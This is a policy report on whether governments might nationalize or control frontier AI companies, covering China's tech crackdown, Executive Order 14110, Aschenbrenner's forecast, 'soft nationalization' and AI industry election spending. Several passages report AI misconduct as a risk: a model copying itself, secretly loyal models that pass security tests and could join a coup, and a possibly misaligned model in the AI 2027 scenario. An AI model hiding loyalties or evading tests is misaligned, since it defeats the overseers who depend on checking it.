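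The Chinese government apparently demanded less control when it invested in DeepSeek than it did at ByteDance, where it got a director for a 1 percent stake in a subsidiary. ETO cites a report that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, including 30 billion from large institutions, among them the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control.

### What the campaign cost

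Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the campaign of 2020 to 2022. Creemers points out that foreigners bore much of the loss, since most of the companies had listed outside mainland China. The campaign also hurt employment within China. An analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group told DigiChina that new hiring at leading platform companies was down 50 percent year on year in December 2021, when technology companies elsewhere were hiring fast. Fewer people were also starting businesses in the sector.

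Venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the most intense year of the campaign, and makers of chips and robots were largely unaffected. The campaign probably discouraged people from building consumer internet companies, while investors kept funding technologies that the government favoured. Its effect in 2022 is harder to judge because pandemic lockdowns and a global downturn in technology were also hurting these companies.

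Officials later eased their pressure on technology companies. At the end of 2022 they promised to support platform companies and let Ant's consumer-finance arm raise 10.5 billion yuan, an approval that Hong Kong Free Press (2023) called a sign of easing. They let Didi register new users again in January 2023. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, interpreted the July 2023 penalties for Ant and Tencent as the end of the campaign.

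The damage to business was one reason for the change. Another DigiChina contributor said the change came about because the economy was weak and entrepreneurs were increasingly discouraged. In January 2023, the national legislature invited a professor who argued that stifling platforms held back the digital economy. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave officials another reason to be flexible, because Chinese companies had to catch up with American ones. But the new rules stayed in place, and regulators kept supervising the companies. On March 23, 2026, Beijing's market regulator and other agencies summoned 12 large platforms over cutthroat competition, according to Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026).

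### When Beijing would go further

The Cairo Review argues that a government with so many ways to influence a company has little need to seize it. A takeover could also do harm, because AI companies depend on talented engineers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized company could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to state computers. The article therefore considers China further from formally nationalizing its AI companies than many American analysts assume, though closer than the United States to steering them in practice. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies already use models from American firms.

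It lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A company or model becomes strategically indispensable and the company resists state guidance, especially on military or security matters.
2. A model contributes to a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with biological weapons, social instability or a flow of political information that regulators cannot contain.
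3. A war or acute crisis begins, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
4. American or allied companies cross a dangerous threshold in capability while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. The government loses control over computing because leading companies rely on foreign clusters, cloud services or capital in ways it finds unacceptable.

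Even then, The Cairo Review expects officials to begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models, control over who gets computing power, and direct instructions to companies. It expects them to take ownership only if those steps failed or if a company had become both central and unmanageable.

This is one analyst's judgement, and the same facts could support a less reassuring one. A government that already has people inside a company and faces no court likely to stop it could seize the company more easily than Washington could. Ant is the closest thing to a test case. It was more valuable than any state bank and its founder had defied his regulators, so it came close to meeting the first condition. The state stopped its share sale, had it sell parts of its business to state companies and fined it, but left the rest in private hands.

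Two of the five conditions resemble reasons people give for expecting a takeover in the United States: a company too powerful to overrule, and an AI system that causes serious harm. Unemployment is not one of the five, although mass job losses could cause the social instability described in the second condition.

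## 2023 and 2024: the first forecasts of a government takeover

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. Over the next year or so, a former OpenAI researcher predicted that Washington would take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, two policy researchers replied that it would gain control in smaller steps, and a commission that advises Congress proposed a national programme to build the technology.

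### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He took the authority for its reporting rules from the Defense Production Act.

The text in the Federal Register (2023) set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, meaning the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A company that was developing such a model, or meant to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

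- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done about the dangers they found.

Until federal guidelines for these tests existed, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

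Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer, but the two thresholds concerned projects of similar size.

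The reporting rules let the government see what companies were doing but not stop them. President Trump revoked the order that set these rules on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The voluntary testing order of June 2026 contains some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. For about 17 months between the revocation and the new order, the federal government had less formal power over AI companies than it had claimed in 2023, even though their models were improving quickly.

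### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that researched ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He says the company dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a memo about its security with the board. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He also runs an investment firm that bets on his expectations about AI.

In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow by 2030. He thinks a government project would be the least bad option, but says his main claim is about what will happen. His argument has four premises:

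1. AI is improving fast enough to reach AGI, and then superintelligence, within a few years.
2. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology.
3. Private companies cannot protect it from foreign spies.
4. Once officials understand all this, they will bring the work under the control of the national-security agencies.

Aschenbrenner bases his case for fast progress on trends in computing. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) sets out the calculation. The computing used for training grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about three, and better algorithms contribute a similar factor, so a model's effective computing grows tenfold each year. Aschenbrenner puts the total between GPT-4 and 2027 at roughly five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, and expects a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expects gains from "unhobbling",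 which means helping a model use abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war. Officials who believed this would not want a company's chief executive to have sole command of the technology, just as they would not want a chief executive to control the nuclear arsenal.

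Situational Awareness covers the security premise in the chapter *lock down the labs*. A spy could steal a model's weights or the algorithmic secrets behind it, some of which a researcher could explain in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner estimates that those secrets could help China as much as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. He notes that Google DeepMind, which may have had the best security of any AI company, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale. Level 3 would hold off a country like North Korea, and level 4 would give a company some chance against the most capable states. A security expert he consulted thought that even after a company's crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner concludes that only a government has the necessary powers, such as vetting staff intensively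 and threatening leakers with prison.

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of the government's response on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid-19 for weeks, and then Congress quickly appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full programme began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be similarly late with AI and then to act suddenly, perhaps after a model hacks a critical system or investigators discover Chinese spies inside an AI company.

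The project he describes need not involve nationalization. He thinks the companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would pay for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

### The premise that matters most

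Aschenbrenner says poor security would be enough to make a government project necessary. But he also says that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, so his security argument depends on how valuable later models will be in a war. His case therefore depends most on the military premise. If AI became very profitable but gave armies no decisive advantage, governments would have much less reason to take over guarding the weights or to worry about who commanded the models. Slower progress would mainly delay the project, although he accepts that ordinary regulation might then be enough.

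A decisive military technology can also stay in private hands. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing is allowed to sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners freely. If AI companies were treated the same way, his forecast could come true without the government owning them or choosing their managers. He compares the project to the Manhattan Project, but the arrangement he thinks most likely is closer to ordinary defence contracting.

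Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most of its technical forecasts had done well. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected models to improve by using more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI released such a model within months. He also predicted that AI would soon master a test of graduate-level science on which the best score he cited was 60 percent. By May 2026, one model had scored 94.3 percent.

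His political forecasts had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a 25 percent payment, which a government preparing for a race it must win would be unlikely to allow. The closest match was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order invoked the Manhattan Project and directed the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science, but it left the AI companies separate and competing.

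The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove right, and Dubach's comparison stops just before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. But if AI progressed about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, slow progress cannot explain why the project had not begun. Either officials did not yet see AI as decisive in war, or they did and preferred to deal with private companies.

Dubach also questions the comparison with the atomic bomb. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, and states could control both, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and researchers abroad can work out many of the algorithms. This is a good reason to doubt that a government could keep a monopoly on advanced AI, but officials might still try to create one.

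### The reply: soft nationalization

Later in 2024, Cheng and Katzke replied to such forecasts in *Soft Nationalization*, the Convergence Analysis post. They agreed that national security concerns would lead the US government to seek more control over AI companies, but thought a complete takeover was unlikely.

American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would worry about losing that lead if they replaced several companies with one state project. A takeover would also be very difficult. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips used for AI, was worth about $3 trillion. Any attempt to take them over would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress. Finally, Cheng and Katzke argued, the government could meet nearly all its security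 needs with less drastic measures.

AI is hard to separate from the rest of Google's business, which protects Google from a takeover much better than OpenAI or Anthropic, since they do little besides AI. A government that wanted to own one frontier company could choose one of those two, but the others would go on building competing models.

Cheng and Katzke divided the available measures, which they call policy levers, into 13 groups. The table gives a mild and a strong example from each group, along with what the state would gain.

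| Group | Mild example | Strong example | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on incidents and customer use | Officials based permanently in the company | Knowledge of what the company is doing |
| Management | Government advisers | Power to appoint executives | Influence over daily decisions, then control of them |
| Government projects | Single contracts | Moving company teams into a federal agency | Power to direct research |
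| Limits on development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a certain size | Early warning, then power to stop training |
| Limits on customers | Lists of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Power to decide who gets a model |
| Limits on use | Reports of misuse | Bans on certain uses | Power to decide what customers do with a model |
| Limits on computing | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters | Power to ration what every developer needs |
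| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment | Power over who works on AI, and where |
| Research | Secrecy rules for some results | State ownership of inventions | Control over who learns how models work |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of break-ins | Compulsory protection and government audits | Better protection of the weights |
| Containment | Isolated computers for testing | A government off switch | Power to shut down a running model |
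| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25 percent | Purchase of the whole company | Some influence, then full control |
| Profits and taxes | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns | Money, but little control |

Executive Order 14110 used the mild measures on training runs and computing clusters. Several of the strong ones would need no change of ownership.

The post illustrates the approach with three imaginary crises. In 2027 China and Saudi Arabia lure away leading American researchers, and the US government restricts researchers' travel and places officials inside the companies. In 2029 US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the government requires security clearances, takes seats on company boards and issues permits for the best chips. In 2035 a biotechnology start-up discovers a way to design extremely dangerous viruses, and the government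 buys the company and bans similar private research. Cheng and Katzke do not claim that any of these events is likely. The only company the government buys is a start-up, whereas their main practical objections to a takeover concern the size of the technology giants.

### Objections to the reply

Among other objections, one reader of the post argued that the legal and financial obstacles would matter only while officials saw AI as a fairly normal technology. A government very worried about superintelligence would find ways around them, the reader said, and the result would be full nationalization or something close to it. The writers replied that the government might want control only over matters such as hacking, weapons and China's access to the technology, so it was unclear what ownership would add. They also expected officials to take several years to become as worried as AI researchers,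 and to try milder measures in the meantime. How well those measures worked would help determine whether officials went further.

The history of the American railways gives each side some support. In 1917 an alarmed government overcame the obstacles to taking over a huge industry, which fits the objection, but it left the owners in place because it could run the trains without buying the railways. The reply about timing is weaker because it depends on worry growing gradually. A single serious incident could leave officials no time to try the milder measures.

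Other readers thought the term "soft nationalization" was too broad, because nobody applies it to other industries that follow rules or sell to the government. Cheng and Katzke accepted the point for many of the individual measures, particularly monitoring, and said they had struggled to find one label for the whole range. This breadth also makes their forecast hard to test. Their 13 groups include nearly everything a government might do to an AI company, so almost any new rule would seem to confirm it. Their claim that the United States would turn to full ownership only as a last resort is easier to test, and nothing up to the end of 2026 contradicts it.

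They also expected government control to increase as AI became more capable. In January 2025, Trump reduced that control by repealing Biden's executive order on AI, which suggests that a new president can interrupt the increase even if the technology keeps improving.

One reader asked whether the government could gain as much control through private pressure as through nationalization. He wondered whether it had influenced OpenAI's choice of directors, such as Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. He offered no evidence of pressure, and a company might want such a director for his knowledge of security. But informal influence would be hard for outsiders to detect, so a government may have more control than the public record shows.

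### A Manhattan Project for AI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and the commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

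One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *us china commission pushes race to agi* (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The companies would therefore stay private, whereas in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the main factories and the bombs. The commission borrowed the project's name and urgency, but it proposed a large government order for AI, with priority over other customers.

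Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. A freelance journalist who examined the report found no evidence for this in its nearly 800 pages, which mentioned AGI only in connection with the recommendation. He also found basic errors, such as calling OpenAI a "closed model". He compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The commission's definition of AGI was also confused. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, it covered systems that were "as good as or better than" people but would also have to outdo the best human minds at every task.

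A reader of his article objected that old Chinese policy documents are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately intend, and that mistakes about product names do not show that AGI is unimportant. Both points are fair, but the commission was asking for an enormous programme because of what China was supposedly doing, so it needed to provide evidence. The reader also warned that China would have little choice but to race if the United States appeared hostile.

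The proposal shows that the idea of a national AI project had become respectable in Washington within months of Aschenbrenner's essay. It is much weaker evidence that the government would start such a project, because the commission can only advise Congress.

### What a forecasting question would miss

In an online forum discussion under *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one reader linked to a question on the prediction market Manifold about an American project like the Manhattan Project, but noted that few people had traded on it. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the price of a bet gives a rough probability. A handful of bettors can move the price a long way when so few people trade, so this market is poor evidence of how likely such a project is.

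The wording of a prediction market's question matters as much as the number of bettors. A market on a "Manhattan-like" project, for example, would need a rule for whether the Genesis Mission settles the question as yes or leaves it open. The executive order that launched the mission invoked the Manhattan Project but did not merge any AI companies.

A question about ownership would be easier to settle but would miss most forms of control. Suppose people could bet on whether the US government will own more than half of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind before 2030. The export restrictions that took two of Anthropic's models off the market would not count, and neither would a golden share, a government director with a veto, or an arrangement like the government's control of the railways in 1918. But the question would resolve as yes if the government rescued one of these companies as it rescued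 General Motors, taking a majority stake but little say in everyday management.

A 3 percent chance of majority ownership could therefore be consistent with a 90 percent chance that the government would control some important decisions. It would be more useful to forecast separately whether a federal agency will have to approve a model before its release, whether the government will appoint a director, whether it will hold a copy of a company's weights, and whether it will own a majority of the shares.

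## 2025: the argument that AI companies' power would provoke state control

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials to take charge of AI mainly because they feared foreign enemies. In 2025 several researchers warned that an AI company, or a few people inside one, could grow powerful enough to defy the government. The argument that a government would step in before that happened depends on several assumptions, and some of the things that would make a company threatening could also keep a government from acting.

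### How a company could gain power over a state

Governments need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers to obey him. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled those systems would no longer need people's cooperation. Political and military leaders are best placed to replace people with AI, but a company's leaders could also gain this kind of power by training models to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots running such a model might pass the army's security tests and later take part in a coup.

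A company can also have power over a government without any secret loyalty. Suppose a ministry replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 clerks with a model from Tarnwell, the invented company. If the clerks had gone on strike, some would have kept working, and the ministry could have hired others. If Tarnwell withdraws its model in a dispute over price, most of the ministry's work stops that day. The ministry could protect itself by paying for a second supplier, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies.

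The Pentagon has already faced a mild form of this problem. In July 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in the journalist Spencer Ackerman's newsletter, Forever Wars. By March 2026 it was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow some military uses of its models. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complaining that the Pentagon was "dependent on this one provider".

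AI companies can use their best models before anyone else does. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few people with sole access to superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design could build up enough power to stage a coup. A company's lead may also widen if its models help to build their successors. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine a company whose models triple its rate of progress on algorithms. In six months it would make progress that would have taken 18 months at its old rate, and a rival without such models would fall another year behind.

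*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting it. The economy now needs people both as workers and as customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI does more of the work, less of the income goes to workers, and AI companies can spend some of their growing wealth on influencing public opinion and government policy. Favourable policies then make them richer. Voters might try to use the state to stop this, but a government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

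The state would also have a reason to protect the companies, just as the British government had when the East India Company paid to keep its Indian territories. So *Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reason to expect that AI companies will become too powerful, but also to doubt that the state will stop them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government that acted early enough could interrupt that progress.

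### The company and the government in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Its main writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In late 2026 the Defense Department begins to buy more from OpenBrain, though slow purchasing procedures hold the department back.

In early 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best human experts, and someone in the administration suggests nationalizing the company. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him that this would ruin a valuable business. He settles for stricter security conditions in OpenBrain's defence contract, but Chinese spies still steal the model. Months later a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be misaligned, and the government puts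 officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain alongside its executives.

The story then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the government combines the leading American AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power and brings in outside researchers to make its models safer. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that serves senior company and government officials, giving them what *AI 2027* calls "power over the fate of humanity". The government gains a large say in running the company without buying it, and the company's leaders keep their positions. A small group drawn from both ends up in charge, so this is not clearly a victory of the state over the company.

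Some of the dates in *AI 2027* have already passed. In the scenario, China starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, which did not happen. OpenBrain's revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, which now looks low for a leading company. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's sales had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, although a rate reached in one month is not the same as a full year's sales. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts after 2026 as much less certain. A second scenario by the same writers, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in 2026, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is a recommendation and simply assumes that the government follows their advice, so it is not evidence of what a government would do.

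### From a company's power to state control

The argument that companies' power would provoke state control has five premises:

1. AI companies gain more and more power over matters that governments care about.
2. Officials notice while they can still do something about it.
3. They see the companies' power as a threat.
4. They have the means to take control.
5. They prefer control to a partnership with the companies.

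The argument requires all five claims to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, but it shows that an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

There is good evidence that the AI industry is becoming more powerful, but less evidence that any one company will stay powerful. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), an essay against government ownership, recalls the alarm about Facebook in the 2010s. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to regulate large technology platforms as utilities, and the government later sued Facebook as a monopoly, but then teenagers lost interest in it. AI companies face similar competition, including from models whose weights anyone can download. But an army that drops one AI supplier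 will probably switch to another, so a government can become more dependent on the industry even while no single company's position is secure.

Officials may not notice a company's growing power in time to take control. After Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, a company could privately use a much better model than any it sold, without telling the government. A secret loyalty trained into a model would be even harder to find, because the people responsible would have tried to hide it. The Pentagon apparently recognised its dependence on Anthropic only when the two disagreed. In *AI 2027*, officials learn what the new model can do because OpenBrain chooses to show them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek more control as it becomes more aware of what AI means for national security. If so, how much control it seeks may depend largely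 on how officials become aware.

Whether officials feel threatened depends on a company's behaviour as well as its power. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued in early 2026 that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. That June he told an interviewer that he had been warning other technology leaders for six months, according to Fortune (2026). Karp's company sells software to the armed forces, so he has a commercial interest in saying that companies should cooperate with them. Even so, the events of 2026 fit his view fairly well, since Anthropic got into trouble with the Pentagon by refusing a request.

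Countries without frontier AI companies cannot nationalize one. In September 2026, Italy's populist Five Star Movement called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the "excessive power of Big Tech". Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses state ownership with national control over data and technology, which private Italian or European companies could also provide. Italian officials who feel threatened by American AI companies would have to build or buy an alternative.

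Governments have courts, police and armies, so the main doubt about the fourth premise is whether they would act soon enough. If a company had models that could disable the government's computers, officials might find out too late. A more ordinary obstacle is that a government can hurt itself by acting against a supplier. The ministry that dismissed 9,000 clerks could send the police to Tarnwell's offices, but it would still need Tarnwell's engineers afterwards.

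The argument's weakest premise is that officials prefer control. A government that can buy the best models and influence them through its contracts has little reason to take on the cost and blame of running a company. In *AI 2027*, the president at first chooses contracts over a takeover. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned against nationalization and opposed even giving the government shares (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely as things were going.

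The argument is therefore stronger for a single company that refuses the government something important than for the whole industry. If the argument is right, officials will try to force such a company to comply. When a company gives the government what it asks for, officials can regard its power as their own.

### How soon a company could earn more than the government

A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly an AI company's finances could reach the scale of a government's. Let *r* be the company's annual revenue, *R* the federal government's annual receipts, and *g* the factor by which the company's revenue grows each year. After *t* years the revenue is *r* × *g*ᵗ. It equals the government's receipts when

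*t* = ln(*R*/*r*) / ln(*g*).

The US Treasury reported federal receipts of about $5.2 trillion for the year to September 2025, about 80 times the $65 billion in revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic. The natural logarithm of 80 is about 4.38. If Anthropic's revenue triples every year, *t* is 4.38/1.10, or about 4.0 years, and its revenue matches federal receipts in mid-2030. If its revenue grows by half every year, *t* is 4.38/0.405, or about 10.8 years, and it matches them in 2037.

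Small changes to the other figures matter much less. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026. Starting from that figure adds less than four months to the fast case and about ten months to the slow one. If federal receipts grow by 4 percent a year, the two cases take about 4.1 and 12.0 years. The result therefore depends mostly on how long fast growth can last. In the original fast case, after four years of tripling, the company would be selling $5.3 trillion of AI a year, about a sixth of what the whole US economy now produces. Few businesses that have tripled their sales in a year kept it up for long, and none did so at anything like this size.

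Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's power to coerce. Walmart's sales were $681 billion in its financial year to January 2025, more than ten times Anthropic's revenue, and nobody expects Walmart to defy the US government. A company must spend most of its revenue on staff and suppliers, and AI companies also spend heavily on computing. A state can tax what is left, change the law, or stop a company's sales, as the US government briefly did with two of Anthropic's models.

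A company can also threaten a state while earning very little from it. The Pentagon contract that led to the complaint about dependence was worth at most $200 million, or 0.3 percent of $65 billion in annual revenue. A start-up with no customers would alarm officials if it alone had a model that could break into military networks. Revenue is a better measure of how much a company can afford to spend on politics. Spending $100 million would take about 0.15 percent of that $65 billion.

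### An industry strong enough to prevent control

Some people instead expect the industry's growing power to keep the government away. AI companies spent little on ordinary lobbying in the early years of the AI boom. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million in federal lobbying spending for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The industry spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026.

Two networks of political committees did most of the spending specifically about AI. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

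| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Funds reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Successful candidates | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

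Individual donors gave more, though not only because of AI. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Republicans still lost the House and nearly every statewide race in Texas, where Musk had spent about $224 million.

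Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help, so the success rates in the table are not evidence that its money worked better. Its best-known victory was in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First had spent $15 million on his side. It is hard to say how either group's spending affected the result.

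The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic funder later distanced himself from it. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In one exception, committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

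Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

But an industry needs much less influence to block a law than to pass one. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A law to buy or seize AI companies would face the same obstacle, and the two networks would probably unite against it, since neither has called for nationalization. Political spending gives less protection against measures that officials can take under existing law. Anthropic had already put tens of millions of dollars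 into politics in the year that the Pentagon blacklisted it and the Commerce Department restricted its models. The money may have made things worse for the company, since it helped candidates whom people close to the administration opposed.

The industry's political power therefore makes full nationalization less likely, but does little to protect an individual company from an angry president. The industry is also divided. Anthropic spent money to get more oversight, so its growing political power could lead to more state control of AI companies, including Anthropic.

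### Whether state control would concentrate power further

Someone who fears a company with too much power may fear a government with that power even more, because a single AI project under government control would have the best models, the state's authority and no domestic competitor. Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024) found it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because of the risk from concentrated power. Forethought thought people should try to make either arrangement safer instead of trying to bring about a single project.

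*AI-Enabled Coups* supports the same conclusion. Heads of government are among the people who could use AI to seize power, so giving them sole command of it would replace one danger with another. The report recommends more government oversight of AI companies, but also recommends that several institutions have access to the best models. This would let the state see more of what companies are doing without letting it run them.

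Replies to the Forethought note raised several arguments on the other side. One reader compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disasters, so more projects mean more draws. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one of five projects would build one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the companies use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes. But competing companies may also take bigger risks to stay ahead, which would increase the difference in risk between one project and five.

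Another reader expected a single project to slow progress greatly, which would be an advantage for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control. But combining several companies' computers could speed progress up, so the overall effect depends on whether that gain would outweigh the extra bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. A third reader thought too little attention had gone to how competently officials would manage the project.

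Some proposals would limit a central project's power. In one, the project would carry out only pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Private companies would turn the results into products and compete for customers. The central project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. Nobody has shown that such limits would hold once the project had the most capable model in the world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a different safeguard, in which several countries would share control under a treaty. Its writer tentatively thinks this is feasible and desirable, but describes the note as unfinished.

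Members of Congress who distrust AI companies may distrust a president from the other party more. They could then vote for inspections or limits on dangerous models but refuse to put one person in charge of everything.

### Ackerman's case for nationalization

Ackerman called for nationalization on October 30, 2026, in Zeteo, a left-wing online publication. He starts from the industry's own beliefs, citing Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ackerman suggests that AI companies are either building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors, and that the public cannot tell which because it cannot see inside the companies. He thinks neither possibility justifies leaving the owners in charge.

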